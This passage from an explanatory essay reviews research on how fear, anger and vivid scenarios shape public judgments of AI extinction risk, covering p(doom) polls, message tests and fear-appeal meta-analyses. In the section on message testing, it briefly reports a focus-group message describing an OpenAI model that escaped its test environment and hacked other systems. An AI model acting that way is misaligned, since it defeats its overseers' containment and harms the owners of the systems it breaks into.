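| Cancer, plain description | $25 (1 in 1,000,000) | $100 (1 in 100,000) |
| Cancer, gruesome description | $100 (1 in 1,000,000) | $100 (1 in 100,000) |

People were willing to pay less than 50% more to avoid an electric shock when it was 99 times as likely. In the arsenic experiment, students who read the gruesome description would typically pay the same amount to avoid the larger risk as the smaller one.

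The arsenic result is weaker than the medians suggest. Each group had only about 25 students, who had to choose from seven fixed amounts, so a few different answers could have changed a median. The average payments did rise with probability, from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. Emotion is also not the only cause of probability neglect, since most people have little idea what to do with very small probabilities even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million.

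Experiments with real shocks had similar results to the hypothetical ones. Loewenstein and colleagues describe studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers measured participants' heart rate and sweating while they waited for a shock. People became more aroused when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people respond to a mental image of the outcome, and that this image is much the same whatever the odds.

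The replication evidence is discouraging, though it does not cover the finding about fear, which matters most here. Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked people to choose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. Most chose the money when they were certain to get their choice, but most chose the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a very large replication project, tested whether emotionally attractive prizes become more popular when they are uncertain. It found a tiny effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. FORRT lists no other replication of the paper. The claim that fear makes people ignore probability therefore rests mainly on small, old studies, and the failure to replicate the kiss result is a reason to trust them less.

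Suppose the claim is right, and two people finish the dark ending of *AI 2027*. One thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths on the first estimate and 1.6 billion on the second. But both readers picture the same bioweapon that leaves no survivors, and they may feel about the same dread. If the second reader then sees good evidence that the risk is really 1%, they may feel hardly any relief. If the first sees good evidence that it is 20%, they may not become much more alarmed. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mostly discuss overreaction to unlikely dangers in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009), but they accept that neglecting probability also makes people respond too little to likely ones.

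A reader who is asked for p(doom) straight after the ending might base their answer on this dread. That answer would be nearly useless, because the reader would have felt the same dread whether the probability was 1% or 20%. The shock experiments also suggest that fear rises most when a danger goes from impossible to possible. If so, the first believable takeover story someone reads should frighten them far more than the fifth, even if the fifth has better arguments.

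Dreading a 1% risk and a 20% risk equally is not always a mistake. A 1% chance of extinction is easily high enough to deserve serious attention, so someone deciding whether to care doesn't need a precise figure. The figure matters once precautions have drawbacks. Pausing AI research for ten years might delay medical treatments that would have saved millions of lives, and whether the pause is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Precautions can also create new risks. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to Virginia to buy petrol. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the extra driving almost certainly put them in more danger.

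### Fear and anger

A story about AI catastrophe can make people angry as well as afraid, particularly if it has a reckless company in it. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that the two emotions had opposite effects on judgments of risk, although both are unpleasant. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, whereas angry people feel sure of what happened and believe that somebody can control it.

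The attacks of 11 September 2001 allowed researchers to test this on a real danger. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* describes the method. The researchers surveyed people nine days after the attacks, through internet-connected televisions in their homes. About eight weeks later, they randomly assigned the same people to media reports chosen to cause either fear or anger, such as a frightening report about bioterrorism or an infuriating one showing people celebrating the attacks. Those who saw the frightening reports gave higher estimates of the risk from terrorism than those who saw the infuriating ones. People who were already more fearful also gave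 higher estimates than people who were already angrier.

Unlike p(doom), these estimates can be compared with what happened. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (Vedantam, 2003) reports that people gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year, and the average American a 48% chance. The 20% estimate would have been right only if attacks had affected more than 50 million Americans. Both groups were far too pessimistic, so the anger reports left people closer to the truth than the fear reports did. This was luck, since neither set of reports contained much information about the probability of another attack.

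The sample was large, but half of it saw one kind of report and half saw the other, with no neutral group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two emotions have different effects than of how far either one moves people from a neutral state. People's estimates also depended on more than emotion. In *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) found in the same sample that judgments of terrorism risk depended on whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, while judgments of everyday risks did not.

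Later evidence is mixed. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated Lerner and Keltner's first three experiments with 780 Americans. They found the expected pattern for general optimism and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for willingness to take risks. An AI catastrophe is a very negative event, so the finding failed to replicate for the kind of event most relevant to AI risk. In experiments with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki and colleagues found no systematic effect of reminders of good or bad experiences on how much risk people took. People took more risks when they felt better, but there was little sign that fear in particular made them cautious.

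If the difference between fear and anger does apply to AI, two stories with identical arguments could push estimates of risk in opposite directions. A story about an AI that nobody understands or can stop should mainly frighten readers and raise their estimates. A story about executives who ignore warnings from their own staff might mainly anger readers. They could become much more hostile to the company but think catastrophe less likely, because somebody is clearly in charge and could be made to act responsibly. The terrorism study found a similar split in the policies people supported. Fearful people tended to favour conciliation, such as better relations with the Muslim world, and angry people tended to favour measures such as deporting foreigners without valid visas. *AI 2027* contains material that could provoke either reaction, so its average effect on readers' estimates could hide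 increases among some readers and decreases among others.

### Large numbers and thoughts of death

Fear can cause overreaction, but people can also feel too little, perhaps especially about the largest disasters. In what psychologists call psychic numbing, each additional death has less emotional effect as the number of victims grows. In a 1997 study by Slovic and others, people valued saving 4,500 refugees more highly when the refugees came from a camp of 11,000 than when they came from a camp of 250,000, where saving the same number felt like a smaller achievement.

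Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish between valuing things by calculation and by feeling. People who calculate keep responding as quantities grow, while people who rely on feeling respond to whether something is there much more than to how much of it there is. When Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people how much they would donate to save pandas, those who saw dots standing for the animals offered more for four than for one, while those who saw photographs offered about the same for both.

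Few people can feel the difference between 8 million deaths and 8 billion. A writer can try to overcome this by following a single character, as novelists do, but a reader who grieves for that character still hasn't grasped the billions of other deaths. This numbing and probability neglect push judgments of risk in opposite directions. A reader may give too much weight to a small chance of extinction and too little to how bad extinction would be, and nobody knows which error is larger.

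Some campaigners think instead that talk of extinction fails because people refuse to think about their own deaths. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and cultural beliefs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply the theory to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that most people will probably dismiss such a stark message after it catches their attention, and that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

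The evidence for the theory is weaker than this suggests. Many Labs 4, a later project in the same series as *Many Labs 2*, tried to replicate one of the theory's classic experiments. In the 1994 original, thinking about their own deaths strengthened American students' preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. The replication, reported in 2022, covered 17 laboratories and about 1,550 participants and did not find the effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original experimenters. Supporters of the theory disputed how the project had handled small samples. One failed replication doesn't refute a theory with hundreds of published experiments behind it, but it does mean that the theory shouldn't be treated as settled.

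Even a successful replication would not have shown that people reject warnings about AI. The experiment measured loyalty to one's country after thinking about death, and a person who then holds existing beliefs more firmly may already believe that technology is out of control. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to engage with the idea. They accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect the public, and they explain this by living memories of the Second World War. That may be right, but nuclear war is as strong a reminder of death as an AI takeover, so their explanation makes familiarity the important factor. In their own message test, extinction performed worst of the themes, but people may have found it implausible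 or remote rather than terrifying.

Older evidence points to a narrower kind of avoidance. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1953 study in which a very frightening talk about dental hygiene led people to avoid the subject afterwards. In 1966, Leventhal and Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have a chest X-ray, but they also cut down more on smoking. People who avoided the X-ray don't seem to have rejected the warning, since they smoked less. They may have believed it and not wanted to know more. A reader of *AI 2027* who stops reading about AI might likewise still think the danger is real, but would miss any evidence that it was smaller or larger than the story implied.

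### When fear helps

Fear is also useful because it interrupts what a person is doing and directs their attention to a possible danger. Loewenstein and colleagues review evidence that people who can't feel fear make worse decisions. In an experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and others, participants drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept choosing them would lose money overall. The other two paid only $50 a card but were safer. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky deck, and learned to avoid it. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such reaction. They returned to the risky decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win.

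The experiment involved only a few patients, and brain damage could have affected their choices in other ways. Loewenstein and his co-authors also point out that the experiment's design favours fearful players. If the risky decks had paid more on average, the patients would have done better than the healthy players. Retirement saving may be a real example of this, as many employees have kept their money in safe funds and given up much higher long-term returns from shares.

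Defenders of vivid scenarios have in mind cases more like flood insurance. Many people don't buy it even when the government pays much of the cost, apparently because floods don't worry them. People who have been through a flood, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it, even when compared with people who give the same estimate of the chance of a flood. The experience seems to make a danger they had already acknowledged feel real enough to act on.

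A frightening AI scenario could do the same for someone who has long accepted that AI might be dangerous but has never thought much about it. They might read the arguments, look at experiments on how AI systems behave, and arrive at a better estimate of the risk, which could be higher or lower than their first reaction to the story. The fear would have helped by prompting them to investigate, even if it wasn't evidence of how likely the danger is.

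## What happens when people are shown AI risk messages in studies?

None of those experiments on fear was about AI, but since 2023 researchers and campaigners have shown people stories, headlines, arguments and talks about AI risk and recorded their reactions. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial in which some people read a full-length takeover scenario, such as *AI 2027*, and others read something else. The existing studies used much shorter material, and several had no comparison group.

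### Stories with and without a victim

The most direct test of vividness is *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, by Ward, Noetel and colleagues. They wrote short stories about AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. They drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to match in length and tone. Then 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

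All the stories raised concern. Those with an individual victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the rating scale, a difference too small for a small study to detect. Readers also found these stories more vivid, and in the researchers' statistical model, vividness accounted for most of the extra concern. The model can't fully establish that vividness was the cause, because the researchers chose which story people read but not how vivid they found it. Someone who was worried by a story for other reasons may have called it vivid afterwards.

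Every participant read about AI doing harm, so the study had no control group to show how much concern would have risen just from answering the same questions twice. The small difference between the versions is therefore better established than the general rise in concern.

Most of the stories came from news reports about harms that already exist. The exception was an invented future in which someone dies from a nerve agent designed with AI, and the version with an individual victim was the most compelling story of all. That is some reason to think vividness also works for future dangers. But a poisoning is easy to picture, whereas a takeover story also has to explain why an AI would want power. One reader of the results objected that making takeover stories too specific seems to backfire, which Ward and colleagues did not test. They also declined to say whether raising concern is good, and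 mention the television series *Chernobyl*, which may have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

A pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared a story with arguments. 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. One gave the views of experts, one described the danger of AI pursuing its goals too literally, one used an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story in which humans gradually lose control. The story had the highest average score for increased concern (1.88) and the text on literal goals had the lowest (1.24), though the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant. 79% of participants said their concern had increased. But Wilson asked people how much the text had changed their concern, which invites them to say that it had, and 20 of the 100 were friends and family.

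### Moving p(doom)

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main poll, which had 500 participants, 65% did not change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a very small change given that the estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

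In the first poll, by contrast, 21 people lowered their estimates after reading an argument for taking AI risk seriously, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered theirs still called the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters had listed counterarguments below each argument, and when they removed these, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The first poll was tiny, but the result fits Hirt and Markman's finding that people make less biased judgments after explaining a second outcome. We may therefore learn little from studies of one-sided messages about how people respond when they also see counterarguments.

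One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Some may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, a high rating for a message is poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind about extinction.

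The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. It implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, so people who had started higher and trusted experts had a good reason to lower their estimates. That may have been the most sensible change in the poll, though a campaigner would call it a failure. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing dangerous tools. Arguments about hostile new agents, the subject of most takeover stories, came next.

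In a 2023 study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, showed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands media items about AI risk, some of them videos. According to *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is about five times the shift AI Impacts found, perhaps because videos and articles persuade better than a paragraph of argument. But in each of the study's ten surveys, all 50 participants saw the same item, so there was no control group. Some participants may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

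### A talk at Harvard

Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised common counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. About 180 people attended. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of the 89 who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

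The average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed where they were. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
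| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among those who had heard a little about the subject, compared with 0.3 points for the whole group.

The link between higher estimates and higher confidence could be a sign of genuine belief updating, as Kestin and Soares think, but it would also appear if the speaker's skill had persuaded the audience more than the argument had. Newcomers should change their estimates most if they are reasoning well, since they have the most to learn, but also if they are easily impressed, since they know the fewest objections. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which doesn't settle the question either, because experts may have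 spotted weaknesses in the argument or simply heard it before.

Before the event, people's risk estimates had no significant relationship with their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more. This gives less support than it might seem to for the idea that vivid warnings correct a failure of imagination. If newcomers had been too calm because they had never pictured the danger, they should have started with lower estimates than everyone else. However, these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they probably weren't typical of people who have never thought about AI risk.

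The event also had no control group and no follow-up a month later. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and some people may have felt pressure to agree because they answered the same question again in the same hall, right after the talk.

### What does a stated p(doom) mean?

Much of the variation between these surveys may come from how the questions were asked. AI Impacts let people answer in a text box, with a slider or by choosing a range. The ranges produced much lower estimates, probably because options such as "less than 1%" made a small number look like a normal answer. The slider produced more changes in both directions because it is hard to select the same number twice. One participant rated how compelling an argument was as four out of five, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The average shift was only 1.3 points, so a few answers like that could distort the result.

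The Harvard survey used seven ranges, and those in the middle were 20 points wide. Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so a move from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. They correctly report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but this means only that the median answer moved up by one range.

The outcome is vague too. "Substantially disempowered" could mean that humans live in cages, or that they live comfortably while machines run the economy. The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which asks for a conditional probability. Suppose someone gives 50% on that assumption, thinks there is a 40% chance that the assumption holds, and puts the risk at 5% otherwise. Their overall p(doom) is

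0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

A headline reporting their answer as 50% would more than double it. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers the same question without the assumption, and their median answer was 5%. The gap between the researchers and the Harvard audience must have several causes, including who came to the event, but the wording is probably one of them.

It is also unclear how seriously people mean their answers. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of American voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may believe in the danger but feel unable to do anything about it, and others may not have thought of "likely" as a claim about probability.

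### The nearest thing to a scenario trial

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to a randomised test of a vivid AI scenario. Field randomly assigned 111 participants with machine learning experience to read one of four short texts. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional account of the near future. Two others were a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an older warning about technology by Bill Joy. The fourth was a neutral comparison, a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

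Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. People who read Aschenbrenner's scenario responded much like those who read the *Wired* article. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews and resist changing them. One participant dismissed what they had read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The study was too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A simple comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and the average effect of vividness on attitudes in Blondé and Girandola's review was 0.31. Aschenbrenner's scenario could therefore have had an ordinary effect without Field detecting it. The result is also weak evidence about the general public, since the participants already knew a lot about AI.

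*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", affects how ordinary Americans see it. This made little or no immediate difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another group extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One extract warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

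Hou and colleagues analysed answers from 97 people in this group, who came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether they became more convinced that humans might lose control of AI, which is the central claim of most takeover stories. These readers may have become gloomier about AI in general but no more convinced of that danger, as the affect heuristic would predict. The difference could also come from the questionnaire, because the researchers asked different questions about control before and after, which makes a real change harder to detect. They also looked only at changes within the group, although they had other groups to compare it with.

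The tone of a warning also matters. For an Oxford master's dissertation, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk: one frightening, one hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% gave existential risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which offset some of its effect. Because the student wrote only one article of each kind, something other than tone may explain part of the difference.

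A precise date, like the one in the title of *AI 2027*, may have less effect than one might expect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed. Losing a job is very different from extinction, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will automatically worry more about a catastrophe if they are told it will come sooner.

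### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Some critics object that extinction warnings might distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, public concern is limited, so time spent on killer robots leaves less for biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

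*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

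The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines mostly didn't reduce concern about present harms, though they should have if the critics were right. In the first experiment they made AI seem more capable of causing present harms too, by 0.18 points. In the third and largest experiment, they had no clear effect on how capable AI seemed of causing present harms, or on how likely or serious people thought those harms would be.

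One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and in the third experiment there was a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to come out significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

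Hoes and Gilardi measured capability by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which, as they acknowledge, mixes two questions. A person might be sure that AI could help someone build a weapon and still doubt that it will happen. They asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments, but the extinction headlines most clearly affected answers to the combined question. Oddly, participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of present harms. Few of them can really think that the end of humanity would matter no more than biased software, so they probably used the scale to express something like general seriousness.

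The experiments are still good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, because reading about extinction does not seem to make people stop caring about present harms, at least immediately afterwards. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

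Her caution is right, because the critics are often talking about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once and rate both highly on a questionnaire, but a legislature has limited hearings, a regulator has limited staff, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both takeover research and discrimination research. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave these questions open. Answering them would require records of budgets, hearings and news coverage rather than another survey of individuals.

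### Choosing between slogans

The study that Trippenbach and colleagues cite against extinction messages instead measured which messages people thought were most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. In October 2025, the study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. It used a method called best-worst choice, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. A message scores well if people often choose it as the most likely and rarely as the least likely.

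An advantage of this method over ordinary ratings is that people can't give every theme the top score. Jobs and children scored highest, and existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

But the scores are only relative. Some theme had to come last, even if every message would have moved people strongly or none would have moved anyone. The method also doesn't show whether a message changes beliefs. A person who already puts p(doom) at 20% might pick the message about children because it seems more likely to persuade their neighbours. Participants also only reported what they thought would move them, and didn't take an action such as signing a petition. The music decoy and the earlier vividness research suggest that such reports are a poor guide to what does move people.

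The test also compared slogans, which can't describe the steps of a catastrophe as a story can. One message told a very short story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did badly, but a single sentence is a poor test of storytelling. Messaging about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death.

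More recent message testing combined themes instead of making them compete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The account that appealed to all of them began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and finally turned to future catastrophes. Starting with present harms may make the later dangers easier to believe. This is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding, because Engagious is a consultancy reporting on its own work, and a focus group that likes a message has not necessarily changed its mind.

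### Did anyone's judgment improve?

The main studies differ so much in what they measured that averaging their results would make no sense.

| Study | People | What they saw | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | 1,794 | One short story, mostly about a present harm | Individual victim or statistics | Concern rose for all stories, slightly more with a victim |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in three experiments | Five headlines | Other headlines or none | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe; no consistent fall in concern about present harms |
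| AI Impacts | About 570 in four polls | One short argument | Before and after, with one decoy | Average p(doom) up about 1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | A talk and discussion | Before and after only | Average estimate up about 6 points, most among newcomers |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | 18 short messages | Messages against each other | Existential risk least preferred |
| Field | 111 | One short reading, in some cases a vivid scenario | Neutral article | No significant effect |
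| Hou and colleagues | 97 in the catastrophe group | Extracts from three articles | Before and after only | More negative about AI overall; unclear on loss of control |

These studies measured whether people became more worried, gave a higher estimate or preferred one message to another, not whether their estimates became more accurate. Researchers often treated an increase as a success. In the Existential Risk Observatory's study, the average estimate moved closer to the truth only if the true figure is above 16.9%, the midpoint between the averages before and after. In the Harvard study, the true figure would have to be above 53.7%. The two studies worded their questions differently, but if the right answer to both were 30%, the videos and articles in the first study would have improved the average estimate, and the talk in the second would have made it worse.

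A better study could randomly assign people to read a frightening scenario, an equally gripping hopeful one, or a dull summary of the same evidence, and then score their forecasts of events in the following year.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a very small experiment in which 42 people estimated the probabilities of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Imagining this crisis may have raised their estimates, whereas a frightening story that simply made people pessimistic would have lowered them. With so few participants, the result could easily be due to chance, but forecasts like these can at least turn out to be right or wrong.

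## Do frightening messages lead people to act?

Studies of AI risk messages have mostly measured worry, probability estimates and preferences, and hardly ever what people did afterwards. Since the 1950s, health researchers have studied whether frightening messages lead people to act, usually with messages about smoking, cancer, HIV or vaccination. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a threat in order to motivate protective action.

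### From fear to action

In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory, which he extended in 1983. According to this theory, people who hear a warning judge both the threat and their ability to cope with it. They judge the threat by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. Their judgment of coping depends on response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action works), self-efficacy (the belief that they can carry it out) and response costs, such as money, effort or discomfort. Roughly,

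coping = response efficacy + self-efficacy − response costs

Nobody can calculate with this, since the three have no common unit. But it shows why a warning can fail even when people fully believe in the danger. Someone may know that tetanus can kill and that a vaccine prevents it, but still not get vaccinated because the nearest clinic is a day's journey away.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, thought that theories of this kind had come to neglect fear itself. Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, builds on an idea from Howard Leventhal, who ran the state fair experiment with the smoking films. Leventhal proposed that frightened people may try to control the danger or only their fear.

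In Witte's model, people first consider how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message without considering what to do. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. If they believe both, they focus on controlling the danger, so they accept the message and act. If they doubt either, they focus on controlling their fear. They may deny the danger, avoid the subject, or decide that the writer is trying to manipulate them, which can make them feel better but doesn't reduce the danger.

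A more frightening message should therefore lead people to act more if they think they can do something about the threat, and to deny or avoid it more if they don't.

The viewer who felt dread at the *AI 2027* video and thought they could do nothing is a clear case of high threat and low efficacy. Vance may be another. He could do far more about AI than almost any other reader, but he doubted that an American pause would help if China carried on, which is a doubt about response efficacy.

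### What the experiments found

In 2000 Witte and Mike Allen pooled the experiments available at the time and found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. As the model predicts, strong fear appeals with high efficacy produced the most behaviour change, and those with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) converted some of these results into standard deviations. Telling people that the recommended action works improved their intentions by 0.34 (24 comparisons) and their behaviour by 0.26 (12 comparisons). Telling them that they could carry it out had almost the same effects, 0.35 and 0.25. However, Witte and Allen's main test counted a message as high in efficacy if it had either kind of statement, so it couldn't show whether people need both.

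*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a much larger review, combined 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), which is about the same size as the average effect of vividness on attitudes. Messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect (0.21), but those with one had about twice the effect (0.43). The researchers looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and found none.

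They also found that fear appeals worked better for things people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Frightening messages about AI are therefore probably better at getting readers to sign a petition than at getting them to spend years in politics. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, the most frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, so a writer may gain little by making a frightening scenario even more frightening. Messages in 89 of the samples mentioned death, and there was no consistent sign that this put people off. This is another reason to doubt that people are unable to engage with warnings of extinction, although none of these messages was about everyone dying.

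Scaring people seems to be much easier than changing what they do. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the samples. In those, the frightening messages raised fear by a full standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour across all the samples.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a different conclusion. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, greater threat and greater efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. Messages high in both did better than the other combinations by 0.31 standard deviations. When efficacy was low, a greater threat tended to make behaviour worse, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

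### Why the reviews disagree

One of the three researchers explained on the blog Sciencer (2016) why they were strict about which studies to include. He thought earlier reviews had included studies that could not answer the question, because a study has to raise both the threat and people's confidence that they can remove it.

Tannenbaum's group asked whether frightening messages work better on average than less frightening ones, a question that any experiment comparing the two can help answer. Peters and his colleagues asked whether the effect of a threat depends on efficacy. Suppose half of an audience believes it can act and moves by 0.6 standard deviations, while the other half feels helpless and doesn't move at all. The average is 0.3, almost exactly what Tannenbaum's group found. Both teams could then be right, because frightening messages would work on average but only affect people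 who think they can do something.

The two teams also meant different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum's group sorted messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement. But drivers can know that seat belts work and are easy to fasten without being told, so many people who saw no such statement probably had high efficacy anyway. The positive effect of messages without efficacy statements therefore doesn't show that fear works on people who feel helpless. The outcomes differed as well, because Tannenbaum's group averaged attitudes and intentions together with behaviour, and people can change their attitudes without changing their behaviour.

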